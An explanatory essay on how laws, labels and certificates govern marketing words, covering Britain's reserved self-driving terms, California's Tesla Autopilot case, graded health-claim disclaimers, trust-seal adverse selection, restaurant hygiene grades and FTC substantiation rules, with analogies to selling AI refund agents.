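The FDA reviews evidence for each type of cancer separately because the causes and risks differ. It will not accept studies of juvenile diabetes as evidence about diabetes in adults. The beta-carotene trials show that it can be dangerous to assume a pill will have the effect a vegetable appeared to have. Likewise, the seller of the refund agent should not offer the agent's record on refunds for unworn clothes as evidence of how it handles disputed card payments.

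Evidence for one use can sometimes support another. The FDA's 2026 draft allows a company to rely on a drug's known effectiveness to support a new dose or group of patients, if this is scientifically justified and the law permits it. A seller could likewise use evidence about clothing refunds to support a claim about shoe refunds, but it would have to argue that the two are similar and let somebody check the argument.

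At a more basic level, the comparison with drugs fails because a drug's composition stays essentially fixed after approval, while an AI agent's configuration may not. A drug manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for any major change to the formula or the way it makes the drug, so patients take essentially the same pill that researchers tested years earlier. The seller of an agent may replace its language model, rewrite its instructions or connect a new payment tool within a month of a test. Changes that make an earlier assessment out of date are called configuration drift. An agent "approved for clothing refunds up to $100" could keep the same indication even after almost everything that produced the evidence for it had changed.

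## When does the law reserve a word?

Legislators can create a reserved term, a word or phrase that the law allows only for products that have passed a named procedure. In Britain, for example, a business can commit an offence by advertising a vehicle for hire as a "taxi" without a taxi licence. From 7 January 2027, Britain will also reserve eight terms for vehicles that can legally drive themselves: "self-driving", "driverless", "drive itself", "drive autonomously", "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous" and "autonomous driving".

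The government drew up this list under section 78 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. According to UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026*, the period for objections ended on 17 October, so the list is already law but has not yet taken effect.

### The authorisation behind the words

Many new cars can steer, brake and keep their distance from the car in front, but the driver must still watch the road. The Act separates these driver assistance systems from self-driving ones by who controls and monitors the vehicle. A vehicle "travels autonomously" if its own equipment controls it and nobody is watching it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to do this safely and legally for at least part of a journey, and a named organisation, the "authorised self-driving entity", must take responsibility for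 it.

The government is still deciding what "safely" requires. Under its draft principles, self-driving vehicles would have to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Officials may also use the principles to monitor vehicles after authorisation, which would help if a software update made a car drive worse.

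The consultation on those principles closed only in September 2026, and the government's target for the full system is the second half of 2027. The reserved terms will therefore take effect before the authorisation procedure does. Companies would then have no legal way to market a car as self-driving in the meantime, so the Act also lets sellers use the terms for vehicles that the transport secretary has listed as self-driving under a 2018 law.

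### Two offences

A business commits the section 78 offence if it uses a reserved term to promote or supply an unauthorised vehicle to people who might use it on the road. The offence extends to equipment, including software, so it covers a kit sold "to make your car self-driving". It also covers other grammatical forms of a reserved term, such as "self-driven", and wording so similar that people would probably mistake it for one.

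Adding a caveat to "self-driving" doesn't make the term legal. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a company that calls a new model "self-driving" but adds that it works "under human supervision". That would be an offence, and so would promising "future self-driving capability, subject to regulatory approval". Even a television advertisement that truthfully said the maker had applied for authorisation to let the car drive itself would break the law. The department reasons that viewers don't take in the exact meaning of every statement and may remember only that the car had something to do with self-driving.

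An American agency would have more trouble defending such a rule after *Pearson v. Shalala*, in which the court preferred disclaimers to bans. The British argument is stronger than the FDA's was, because a driver who misunderstands an advertisement can kill someone. But it still depends on evidence about how people read disclaimers.

Section 79 creates a broader offence that doesn't depend on any particular word. A business commits it with any promotional communication that is likely to confuse road users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally. An advertisement that shows such a car moving with nobody at the wheel could qualify, even if the advertisement is for car insurance. Under the Act, courts must assume that an unauthorised vehicle can't drive itself, so a manufacturer can't defend its advertisement by demonstrating that the car can.

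Section 78 has three defences. The first covers terms that nobody could reasonably connect with automation, such as "self-drive van hire", where the customer does the driving. The second protects advertising aimed only at people outside Great Britain, if the business took proper care to keep it from British users or make clear it was not meant for them. The third protects businesses, such as newspapers, that carry another company's advertisement with no reason to suspect it is illegal. Section 79 gives newspapers a similar defence, and lets any business escape conviction by proving it took all reasonable precautions against confusing people.

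Both offences carry up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. Directors and managers can be personally guilty if they agreed to the offence or if their neglect led to it. The transport secretary can also ask a court to stop an advertisement and order a correction, or can accept a company's promise to change it (Morgan Lewis, *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK*, 2026).

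### Wipers and robotaxis

"Automated" and "autonomous" are the hardest words on the list because carmakers use them for many ordinary parts. Under the new rules, a seller can still advertise "automated windscreen wipers" or "autonomous emergency braking" on any car. The 2025 draft restricted the two words only when they described the vehicle as a whole. The final version also covers a vehicle's "overall driving functionality or capability", according to Pinsent Masons' *Car makers face ‘self-driving’ marketing restrictions in Britain*. The draft might have allowed a phrase such as "a car with autonomous capability".

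Some respondents to the consultation wanted to add "robotaxi" and "AI driver" to the list. Solicitors Journal's *New regulations protect terms for vehicles* reports that the government left both to the confusion offence. The minister gave no reason specific to either term, but the department had already explained why it wanted a short list. The Law Commissions, which designed the offences, had recommended reserving only the terms most likely to make people stop watching the road, with a power to add others if consumer research showed a need.

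"Robotaxi" is also a poor fit for an offence that protects people who control a vehicle. A taxi passenger isn't driving, and the consultation paper states that passengers are not "end-users" under the Act. A company can therefore advertise a "self-driving trial" to passengers while a trained safety driver sits in front, but it can't offer car owners a trial of unauthorised "self-driving software", because they might believe the name and neglect their driving.

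The department's list also omits brand names such as Tesla's "Autopilot", Nissan's "ProPILOT" and Volvo's "Pilot Assist". The department thought a company might be able to use such a name without misleading anyone, depending on the rest of its marketing.

### Arguments in the consultation

The government said that reserving the words would protect the authorisation process, keep people safe and build trust in the technology. If any carmaker could write "self-driving", a competitor would gain little from spending money on authorisation. For the safety argument, the department relied on surveys that found confusion among drivers. *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026), a later survey for the same department, found that about half of people either believed they could already buy a self-driving car in the UK or didn't know.

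The department also cited a March 2025 crash in China that killed three students. The Xiaomi car involved had been running in a mode called "Navigation on Autopilot". The following month, Chinese officials told carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous", "smart" or "intelligent" driving, and Xiaomi renamed its "Pilot Pro" system "Assisted Driving Pro". The renaming shows how quickly carmakers can change their wording when a regulator insists, but we can't tell from one crash whether a name caused a driver to stop paying attention.

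Most respondents supported the list, including major self-driving companies, insurers and road safety organisations, according to the minister's letter quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). The self-driving companies had a commercial interest in the list, since they will be able to use words that their cheaper rivals can't.

The more useful responses came from supporters who saw problems. ITS UK, the transport technology association, warned in its *Open Call for Evidence* (2025) that two vehicles could both be called "automated" even though one was much more limited. The same word could describe a car that drives itself only on motorways in good weather and one that can drive through a city at night. The association also asked whether a vehicle is "driverless" if a remote operator can intervene, and wanted each term clearly defined.

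In *AVs* (2025), techUK, the technology industry's trade body, worried about who counts as an end-user. It asked whether somebody would commit an offence if a bus company tested a vehicle with a "self-driving vehicle" sticker on it and the sticker misled one of the company's own employees. It also asked for guidance on enforcement, which the government was still considering in July 2026.

The ASA (2025), Britain's main advertising regulator, wanted to know what "confusing" would mean under section 79. In ordinary misleading-advertising cases, it asks whether the advertisement would lead an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant, to make a different decision about the product. That test may not apply to section 79, which is about road safety rather than buying decisions. If the ASA couldn't tell where the boundary lay, a small car dealer probably can't either.

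### California's case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) addressed the same problem using a general rule against misleading advertising. From May 2021, Tesla's website advertised driver assistance as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not make such trips without supervision, and in November 2023 the DMV brought formal accusations that put Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state at risk.

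Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had waited too long to object. It also argued that the case violated its right to free speech (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations*, 2023). In June 2024, an administrative judge refused to dismiss the case but did not yet decide whether the accusations were true (Claims Journal, *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024).

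After a five-day hearing in July 2025, a judge concluded that Tesla's use of both names was misleading and broke state law. The judge placed the names in a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

The judge proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. The DMV accepted the findings in December but softened the penalty, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently set aside the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" or face a one-month suspension of its dealer licence. Tesla stopped using the term in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would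 not impose a suspension.

Later that month, Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to cancel the order, calling it "deeply flawed" (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). So Tesla has changed its advertising but has not accepted that the old advertising was false.

In the United States, Tesla now sells the system as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the DMV was satisfied with the added word. British law would almost certainly forbid the same name, since the consultation paper rejects "self-driving" even with this kind of caveat. Dutch regulators approved a more restricted version in April 2026 but stated that a car using it "is not self-driving". Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla's European websites had switched to "Tesla Assisted Driving" by October, and TechRadar's *Tesla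 forced to rename 'misleading' Full Self-Driving technology* reports that the change also covers the UK. Germany's transport minister had called the old name "misleading". Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, describes the new name as a calculated attempt to win the votes Tesla needs for approval across the EU.

### SAE levels and marketing names

Engineers already have a graded vocabulary for driving automation. SAE International, a standards body, defines six levels in its document J3016. Level 0 has no sustained automation. At level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises. A level 3 system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must take over when it signals. At level 4 the system can deal with its own failures within those conditions, and at level 5 it can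 drive anywhere a person could.

Britain's legal boundary falls roughly between level 2 and level 3, the first level at which the driver may stop watching the road. Marketing names are not tied to the levels. "Full Self-Driving" sounds like level 5, but a system that steers and controls speed under a driver's constant supervision is level 2.

Stating the level in the advertisement would correct that impression, at least for buyers who know the scale, but it would tell them little about quality. The levels describe how a system and a person divide the work, so a bad level 3 system can be more dangerous than a good level 2 one. Manufacturers also assign the level themselves, based on what they designed the system to do, and no examiner has to confirm it. A level 3 car therefore still has to pass the safety test before it can be called "self-driving" in Britain.

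### Environmental claims in the European Union

EU Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, prohibits companies from making generic environmental claims, such as "eco-friendly" or "green", unless they can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance that is relevant to the claim. They can do this with the EU Ecolabel, for example, or an officially recognised national equivalent.

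Companies can also avoid the ban by being specific. The directive treats "climate-friendly packaging" as generic, but not a statement that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources. The details must appear clearly and prominently in the same place as the claim, so a link to another page isn't enough. Under a similar rule, a seller of AI agents could write "production-ready" only if it stated beside those words which version had worked, where, and for how long.

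The directive is stricter about sustainability labels. A company may display one only if a public authority established it or it is based on a certification scheme. The scheme must be open to all traders who meet its requirements, and an independent third party must check compliance. Companies can therefore no longer award themselves labels of their own design. The directive also bans claims about an entire product that are true of only one part, such as "made with recycled material" when only the packaging is recycled. An AI company would be doing much the same thing if it called its agent "audited" when only the agent's data storage had been examined.

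### Closed lists and general bans

The table compares the four rules. The third column matters most to a seller who wants to keep an attractive word and explain it.

| Rule | What it restricts | Can an explanation make the wording legal? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, section 78 | Eight listed terms for unauthorised vehicles | No |
| Britain, section 79 | Anything likely to confuse users about self-driving | Yes, if it prevents the confusion |
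| California's advertising rule | Misleading advertising | Sometimes; the DMV accepted "(Supervised)" |
| EU Directive 2024/825 | Generic environmental claims and uncertified labels | Yes for claims, if specific and prominent; no for labels |

A closed list is easy to apply. A carmaker's lawyer can check a brochure for eight terms in a few minutes, and a prosecutor doesn't have to show that anybody misunderstood them. But a marketing department can get around the list by choosing a word that isn't on it. The obvious candidate in Britain is "Autopilot", which remains legal unless the overall marketing is likely to confuse people.

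A general ban covers "Autopilot", "robotaxi" and any term sellers invent later, but somebody has to prove the effect of the words. In California, almost five years passed between the advertisements in the DMV's case and Tesla's decision to drop the name. In a separate lawsuit by Tesla buyers, a federal appeals court ruled in October 2026 that they could not sue as a class because there was no proof that they had all seen the same statement, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. A prosecutor using section 78 would not need to prove what any buyer had seen.

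Britain's combination is probably better than either rule alone. The list settles the clearest cases with little effort, and the confusion offence discourages sellers from switching to a close synonym. Until the government publishes guidance, the offence may be too strong a deterrent, because an honest company risks prosecution for confusing people in ways nobody has defined. The government can later add a word to the section 78 list if it repeatedly causes problems under section 79.

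The list also depends on a procedure that a good product can pass. British carmakers can at least apply for listing while the government finishes the authorisation rules, and a European soap maker can apply for the Ecolabel. The seller of a refund agent has no equivalent procedure. If a government reserved "autonomous" for authorised AI agents before anyone could authorise them, it would ban the word for both careful and careless sellers, which would not help buyers tell them apart.

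## Do graded labels inform buyers or mislead them?

A law can restrict who uses a word without controlling how readers understand it. In *Pearson v. Shalala*, the judges doubted that the FDA could show that disclaimers on health claims confuse shoppers. Researchers have since tested such disclaimers on thousands of people, and many of their findings support the FDA. People usually put letter grades in roughly the right order, but they often fail to rank the same grades written out in words. They also tend to treat a grade for the evidence as a grade for the product. A separate problem is that sellers with the worst products may be the most eager to get a label.

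### Health claims in words and letters

In the FDA working paper *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers on the Communication Impacts*, Derby and Levy (2005) showed food labels to 1,920 shoppers in five American malls. Each shopper saw one product with a graded claim and one without, and rated how certain the science behind each was from 1 to 7. The claims ranged from one linking calcium and osteoporosis, which has strong evidence, to one linking lycopene (a substance in tomatoes) and cancer, which has very little. Some labels expressed the grade in words, such as "promising but not conclusive" for a B and "very limited and preliminary" for a D. Others gave the letter, in a sentence or as a tick on a small report card.

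Shoppers who read "very limited and preliminary" were, on average, about as sure of the science as those who read "promising but not conclusive", so the wording did not convey the difference the FDA intended. With letter grades, shoppers' certainty did fall as the grade dropped from B to D.

But shoppers who saw a B on the tuna or a C on the eggs were *more* certain of the science than shoppers who saw the same claim with no grade. In the experiment, as on real packages, claims that met the FDA's highest standard carried no grade, and shoppers apparently didn't know that an ungraded claim was the strongest kind. Derby and Levy also suggest that people read health claims as marketing and take a mild disclaimer as a sign that the company is being honest. If so, a seller of AI agents could gain trust by admitting to a small weakness.

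Other researchers, from the International Food Information Council Foundation, gave people the easier task of sorting four worded claims by strength while seeing them side by side. According to staff comments from the US Federal Trade Commission, *Assessing Consumer Perceptions of Health Claims* (2006), only 22% got the order right, and a third rated the D claim as the strongest. Guessing would produce the right order about 4% of the time, so the wording helped somewhat, but not enough for a shopper to rely on it.

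The commission's staff had better results with blunter wording. In a series of tests, they showed about 1,300 people advertisements for a fictional vitamin supplement. When the advertisement said scientists had "now proven" that the vitamins reduce the risk of cancer, 58% of readers thought scientists were sure. That fell to 22% when it said the evidence "looks promising" but longer research was needed, to 10% when it warned that some studies had failed to find any protection, and to 5% when a boxed statement said that *most* studies had failed to find any. These warnings describe study results, while the FDA's wording mainly attached adjectives to the evidence. A buyer of the refund agent would probably learn more from "two of our ten test shops found wrong refunds" than from "limited evidence of accuracy".

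Averages can hide a lot of misunderstanding. In a later test of the boxed statement, a third of readers still rated the evidence above the middle of the scale. In Derby and Levy's study, the grade had the right effect on average, but 40% of shoppers who read that the lycopene claim had a D still rated the science at 5 or higher out of 7.

In *Consumer Understanding and Use of Health Information on Product Labels*, Teratanavat, Hooker and colleagues (2004) showed 372 marketing students a box of soy crackers. The label carried either no health claim or a claim at one of the four levels, from A to D, with both the FDA's wording and a report card. The students recognised the D claim as weaker than the rest, but rated the evidence for A and B about the same. The paper suggests that two levels might work better than four.

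The report card did help. The commission's staff describe a comparison from the same research in which students rated the certainty of a top-level claim at 5.02 out of 7 when it came with an "A" on a card, and at 4.11 when it had no card. But Hooker and Teratanavat also collected people's thoughts about the labels, and they report in *Dissecting qualified health claims* that people used the card to judge the overall quality of the food instead of the strength of the evidence.

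The largest experiment is FDA's *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims*, which 7,440 American adults took online in 2007. Each person saw the label of one product and rated the evidence for its claim from 1 to 5. The table shows how much a grade changed the average rating, compared with the same claim without a grade or disclaimer. A grade of B or lower should reduce the rating, so every number should be negative. "n.s." means the difference is not statistically significant.

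| Grade and claim | Food, in words | Food, as a letter | Supplement, in words | Supplement, as a letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: omega-3 and heart disease | −0.83 | −0.23 (n.s.) | +0.31 (n.s.) | +0.52 |
| C: olive oil fats and heart disease | −1.35 | −1.22 | −0.68 (n.s.) | −1.13 |
| D: green tea and breast cancer | −1.60 | −2.22 | −1.32 | −1.62 |
| D: green tea and prostate cancer | −2.59 | −2.58 | −0.69 (n.s.) | −1.02 |

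The letters C and D worked on both kinds of product. The letter B did not significantly change the rating on foods but raised it on supplements. On foods, B also made people think the product was 0.92 points more likely to prevent heart disease. Words worked much better on foods than they had in the malls, possibly because this experiment used wording that the FDA had allowed for those claims.

This time the researchers also tested explicit labels for the strongest claims, either an "A" or the words "very strong scientific evidence suggests". These helped in some cases, but FDA concluded that none of the schemes consistently separated A claims from B claims. That boundary mattered most because qualified scientists agreed only on the A claims. A scheme for AI agents could have the same trouble with "audited" and "reviewed", because people without accounting training hear both as praise. It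 would probably need few levels and a label for each, including one for products nobody has examined.

### "Breakthrough" and "Autopilot"

Congress created the "breakthrough" designation to speed up work on drugs for serious illnesses when early results suggest an advantage over existing treatments. The designation describes how the FDA handles a drug, and a breakthrough drug can still turn out to be mediocre. *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015), by Tamar Krishnamurti and colleagues, tested whether the public understands this.

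About 600 American adults took part, according to *New Study Finds Public May Misunderstand FDA Breakthrough Designation for New Drugs*, a law firm's summary, but the trial's registry entry gives 458. Each read one of five descriptions of the same made-up lung-cancer drug. According to The Rheumatologist, the first gave only the facts: tumours shrank in about half of patients, the effect lasted seven months, and there were side effects such as nausea. The second added "promising" and the third "breakthrough". The last two used "breakthrough" with an explanation, such as a warning that continued approval might depend on further trials.

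About 25% of people who read "breakthrough" or "promising" thought the drug was very effective, against 11% of those who read only the facts, according to Fierce Pharma's *JAMA*. Up to 60% of those who read one of the two words called the evidence strong, against 43% of those who read only the facts. Consultant360's *FDA's 'breakthrough drug' terminology confuses the public* adds that 31% of those who read "breakthrough" without an explanation wrongly believed that the drug had been proven to save lives. Explanations cut that share to between 10% and 16%. But when participants had to choose between two drugs for a life-threatening condition, more than 90% took the one with "breakthrough" in its description.

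Doctors made a similar mistake. *What Do Doctors Know About FDA Drug Approval Standards* (Deak, 2016) reports that Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues contacted 1,148 American internists and specialists for a survey, and 692 replied. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that 52% wrongly believed a drug needs strong evidence from randomised trials to earn the designation. Since even doctors misunderstood a label used in their own field, a company's purchasing department may not understand "certified" much better than a shop owner does.

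Misunderstanding a driver-assistance system can be fatal. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group. Interviewers named level 2 systems, but not their makers, and asked what would be safe to do while using them. Each driver answered about two of the five systems, chosen at random. InsideEVs' *IIHS* reports that 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% for Nissan's "ProPilot Assist" and 27% for Cadillac's "Super Cruise". It also reports that 6% thought it would be safe to nap while using "Autopilot", about twice the share for the other names.

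The names gave people an almost backwards idea of which systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Digital Trends points out that Super Cruise did allow this in the right conditions, yet it had the lowest of those three figures.

According to Consumer Watchdog's *Misconceptions about Tesla’s Autopilot feature were found to be especially common*, Tesla objected that the survey did not represent its owners or people with experience of Autopilot. This fairly limits what the survey shows about accidents, but it is a weaker defence of the name, because people see advertising before they own the car. A better objection is that many drivers had probably heard of Autopilot in the news, so the survey can't separate the effect of the name from that of Tesla's reputation.

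None of these participants read a label on an AI agent. Buyers who can try an agent before paying may correct some mistakes, so the effects could be smaller. Still, "autonomous" and "production-ready", like "breakthrough" and "Autopilot", suggest results that the seller hasn't stated.

### Why bad sellers may want certificates more

Even if buyers understand exactly what a certificate means, it can mislead them if it mainly attracts sellers of worse agents. Economists call this kind of problem adverse selection. It occurs when one side of a market knows something the other side can't see, and an offer attracts mainly the people who are worst for whoever is making it. For example, an annuity, which pays an income for life, appeals most to people who expect to live a long time, and they cost the company that sells it the most. Similarly, the seller of a good refund agent may have well-known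 customers who will vouch for it, while the seller of a bad one has more need to rely on the certifier's reputation.

In a hypothetical market of 100 refund agents, half are good. Sellers apply for certificates for 40% of the good agents and 80% of the bad ones, so the examiner sees 20 good agents and 40 bad ones. The examiner passes 90% of the good agents it sees. The table shows the results if it passes 80% of the bad ones and if it passes only 10%.

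| | Lax examiner (passes 80% of bad applicants) | Strict examiner (passes 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Good agents with a certificate | 18 | 18 |
| Bad agents with a certificate | 32 | 4 |
| Share of certified agents that are good | 36% | 82% |
| Share of uncertified agents that are good | 64% | 41% |

A buyer who knew only whether an agent was certified would do better to avoid agents certified by the lax examiner, even though that examiner is more likely to pass a good applicant than a bad one.

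The condition for a useful certificate comes from Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*. A certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if a good seller is more likely to hold one than a bad seller is:

P(certified | good) > P(certified | bad)

In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. The right side is 0.8 times the pass rate for bad applicants, which gives 0.64 for the lax examiner and 0.08 for the strict one. The two sides are equal at a pass rate of 45%, so an examiner who passes more than 45% of bad applicants makes the certificate worse than useless, though the threshold depends on who applies.

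Buyers can't learn much from the examiner's overall failure rate either. The lax examiner fails 10 of its 60 applicants, so it could truthfully advertise that it fails one in six.

### Online trust seals

Edelman tested the condition on real certificates. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certification company, often on the page where customers registered or paid. Edelman compared the companies on TRUSTe's membership list with about half a million popular websites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose advisory board included Edelman. SiteAdvisor's software gave each website a fresh email address and counted the junk mail sent to it. It also installed the programs each site offered and checked them for spyware.

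By this measure, 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites (50 of 924) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. One certified company, Direct Revenue, made advertising software that could reinstall itself after users removed it.

Certified sites may have looked worse only because they were more complicated and had more ways to fail. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and TRUSTe's members still did significantly worse. This is probably partly because TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy, so a certified site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still comply. Edelman argues that ordinary users took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general, much as shoppers took a grade for evidence as a grade for food.

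The data also leave out the sites that applied and failed, so they can't show whether bad sites applied more often, as in the example, or whether TRUSTe passed too many of them.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion. It called its process rigorous and said that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. The failure rate is a weak defence, since it is lower than the lax examiner's. TRUSTe also pointed out that two of the four bad examples Edelman had named no longer held certificates, which Edelman (2006) acknowledged. TRUSTe's handling of complaints was harder to defend, since it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required a member to change anything as a result of any of them.

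The TRUSTe seal seems to have lost value gradually. None of the 28 members in January 1998 later proved untrustworthy in SiteAdvisor's tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 did. The trend is only approximate because Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour. It fits the idea that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which less trustworthy companies then used until buyers noticed.

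A competing seal, BBBOnLine, had about three dozen rules on privacy and required applicants to belong to a local business bureau with its own standards. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the data (1%) were untrustworthy. This suggests that stricter checks helped, but three sites are too few to be sure. When Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads, the estimate for BBBOnLine associated its seal with less trustworthy sites, though again not significantly. Strictness also had drawbacks, as BBBOnLine built up a backlog, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

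### Who pays the examiner

TRUSTe charged its members up to $7,999 a year and, as Edelman notes, earned nothing when it refused to certify a site. In the refund-agent example, the lax examiner issues 50 certificates and the strict one issues 22. If both charge the same amount per certificate, the strict examiner earns less than half as much for more work.

The conflict gets worse when sellers can also choose their examiner. A seller that fails with one firm can take its money to another, so the strict firm loses a customer and the bad agent still gets its badge. This can happen without corruption, as long as each firm notices which of its habits lose business. The allegations against Delve's auditors describe an extreme case.

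A strict examiner could recover some of the difference by charging higher fees, but only if buyers knew before they bought that its certificate was worth more. Edelman suggests that certificates can survive for years when some buyers are naive or learn slowly. Meanwhile, a seller can measure what it gains from the seal by showing it to half of its visitors and comparing sales.

BBBOnLine also took money from the companies it certified, up to $7,000 a year, so payment by sellers doesn't have to ruin a scheme. But the scheme does have to counter the incentive to pass the companies that pay it. Examiners could charge every applicant the same fee whether it passes or fails, which would remove the direct reward for passing it. Edelman proposes making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes and having them publish the complaints they receive. TRUSTe's terms, by contrast, prohibited users from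 relying on its certifications.

### Restaurant grades

Restaurant hygiene grades avoid most of these problems. The inspector is a public official the restaurant doesn't choose, and in cities such as Los Angeles and New York, diners can see the grade on a card.

The letter grades that Los Angeles introduced for restaurants in 1998 were for years the standard example of a label that works. A 2003 study by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by 20% compared with the rest of California, that inspection scores rose by about 5%, and that restaurants with an A earned more.

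Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) concluded in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that the 20% figure is not supported by the evidence. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit southern California shortly before the grades were introduced. They found that illness dropped just as sharply in 1998 in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. A few outbreaks accounted for most of the hospital admissions, so an ordinary lull in outbreaks could easily be mistaken for the effect of a policy.

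Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in a reply. Admissions in Los Angeles fell clearly compared with central and northern California, but they acknowledge that the difference from the rest of southern California was not significant. The comparison within southern California is more convincing because the outbreak hit that region, and it leaves little support for the 20% figure. But it doesn't show that the grades failed. Ho and colleagues found that better methods could miss even a substantial effect, because there were too few outbreaks to analyse.

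Higher scores are also ambiguous, since cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors could produce them. The Transparency Policy Project cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Public inspectors don't depend on fees from restaurants, but they may still want to avoid arguments with owners.

*Digitizing Disclosure* provides better evidence that a label can change behaviour. After Yelp began showing San Francisco's hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to restaurants with higher scores. Yelp then added an alert that appeared only on the pages of restaurants with poor scores and high-risk violations, and intentions fell by a further 9%. The alert did not change the city's score, so the further drop came from how Yelp presented it. Restaurants that received an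 alert were also less likely to get a second one.

### When a label helps

Yelp's alert met several conditions that TRUSTe's seal did not. The examiner had no fee to lose, and bad restaurants couldn't opt out. Customers saw the warning while deciding where to eat, and it concerned something they cared about.

The rule against opting out matters a great deal. Maricopa County in Arizona lets restaurant managers decide, when the inspector arrives, whether they want a letter grade. According to *Incomplete Disclosure*, only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade, and the best A restaurants were less likely to post one than the weaker A restaurants. The paper's explanation is that restaurants near a boundary use the grade to stand out, while the best ones show confidence by declining it. If the sellers of the best AI agents do the same, a voluntary certificate will attract too few of them, as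 in the example of the 100 agents.

Sellers can also avoid a graded scale by making claims it doesn't cover. *Qualified Health Claims on Package Labels* examined more than 1,200 cases in which a company could have used one of the FDA's qualified claims. Few companies did, and they more often chose structure/function claims, many of which had little science behind them. A graded label therefore helps most when sellers can't make equally appealing claims without a grade.

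Even a compulsory label from a public examiner can influence judgments about qualities it doesn't measure. In *Effect of Information on Consumer Perception*, Kang found that New York restaurants with an A for hygiene also had higher ratings for food, decor, service and price. The letter had a larger effect than the underlying inspection score. This suggests that diners were reacting partly to the A itself, although good restaurants may also be cleaner. A label for an AI agent would have to name what the examiner tested, because "Refund limits: A" is harder to misread than "A".

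## What must a company already be able to prove about its agent?

Companies that advertise in the United States already need evidence, which lawyers call substantiation, for much of what they claim about an AI agent, although nobody has to give the agent a grade. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, requires substantiation for all kinds of advertising, so the FTC doesn't need a special law for AI.

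### A reasonable basis

In a policy statement on advertising, the FTC (1984) requires companies to have a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim before they publish it. An objective claim is one that evidence could prove or disprove, such as "pays 95% of refunds correctly". The FTC reasons that such a claim implies the seller has grounds for it, and that people would rely on it less if they knew the seller had none. A seller who guesses the 95% figure therefore breaks the law even if the guess is right.

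Evidence gathered after the advertising has run may persuade the FTC not to bring a case, or to impose a narrower order. But the seller remains liable, and the FTC won't wait while a company runs the tests it should have run before advertising. This is a problem for companies that launch an agent first and measure its mistakes afterwards.

If a seller uses phrases such as "tests prove" or "studies show" in an advertisement, it needs at least the evidence it has advertised. If the wording implies more evidence than it states, the seller needs whatever evidence readers would reasonably expect it to have.

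When an advertisement suggests no particular level of proof, the FTC considers the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. For the refund agent, most of these factors support requiring real figures. Wrong refunds cost shops money, and payment records make them fairly cheap to count. Expert opinion is less helpful because standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025). The firm expects those standards to require information about how the company trained and tested its model.

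The seller must have the evidence but doesn't have to publish it. The FTC can demand to see it, while a shop owner can only ask. So although the AI Agent Index lists 25 agents with no published safety results, their developers may all be complying with this rule.

A certificate isn't a complete defence either. The FTC says that approval from an industry self-regulation group will not automatically protect a company from prosecution.

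### Puffery

The FTC doesn't expect companies to prove everything in an advertisement. In its policy on deception, the FTC (1983) says it will generally ignore puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. Calling a product "the friendliest agent on earth" would probably count as puffery.

Context can turn an exaggeration into a factual claim. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was puffery. The FTC disagreed because the advertisement made other grossly exaggerated claims, and alongside them the phrase would lead people to believe that the antenna was better than others.

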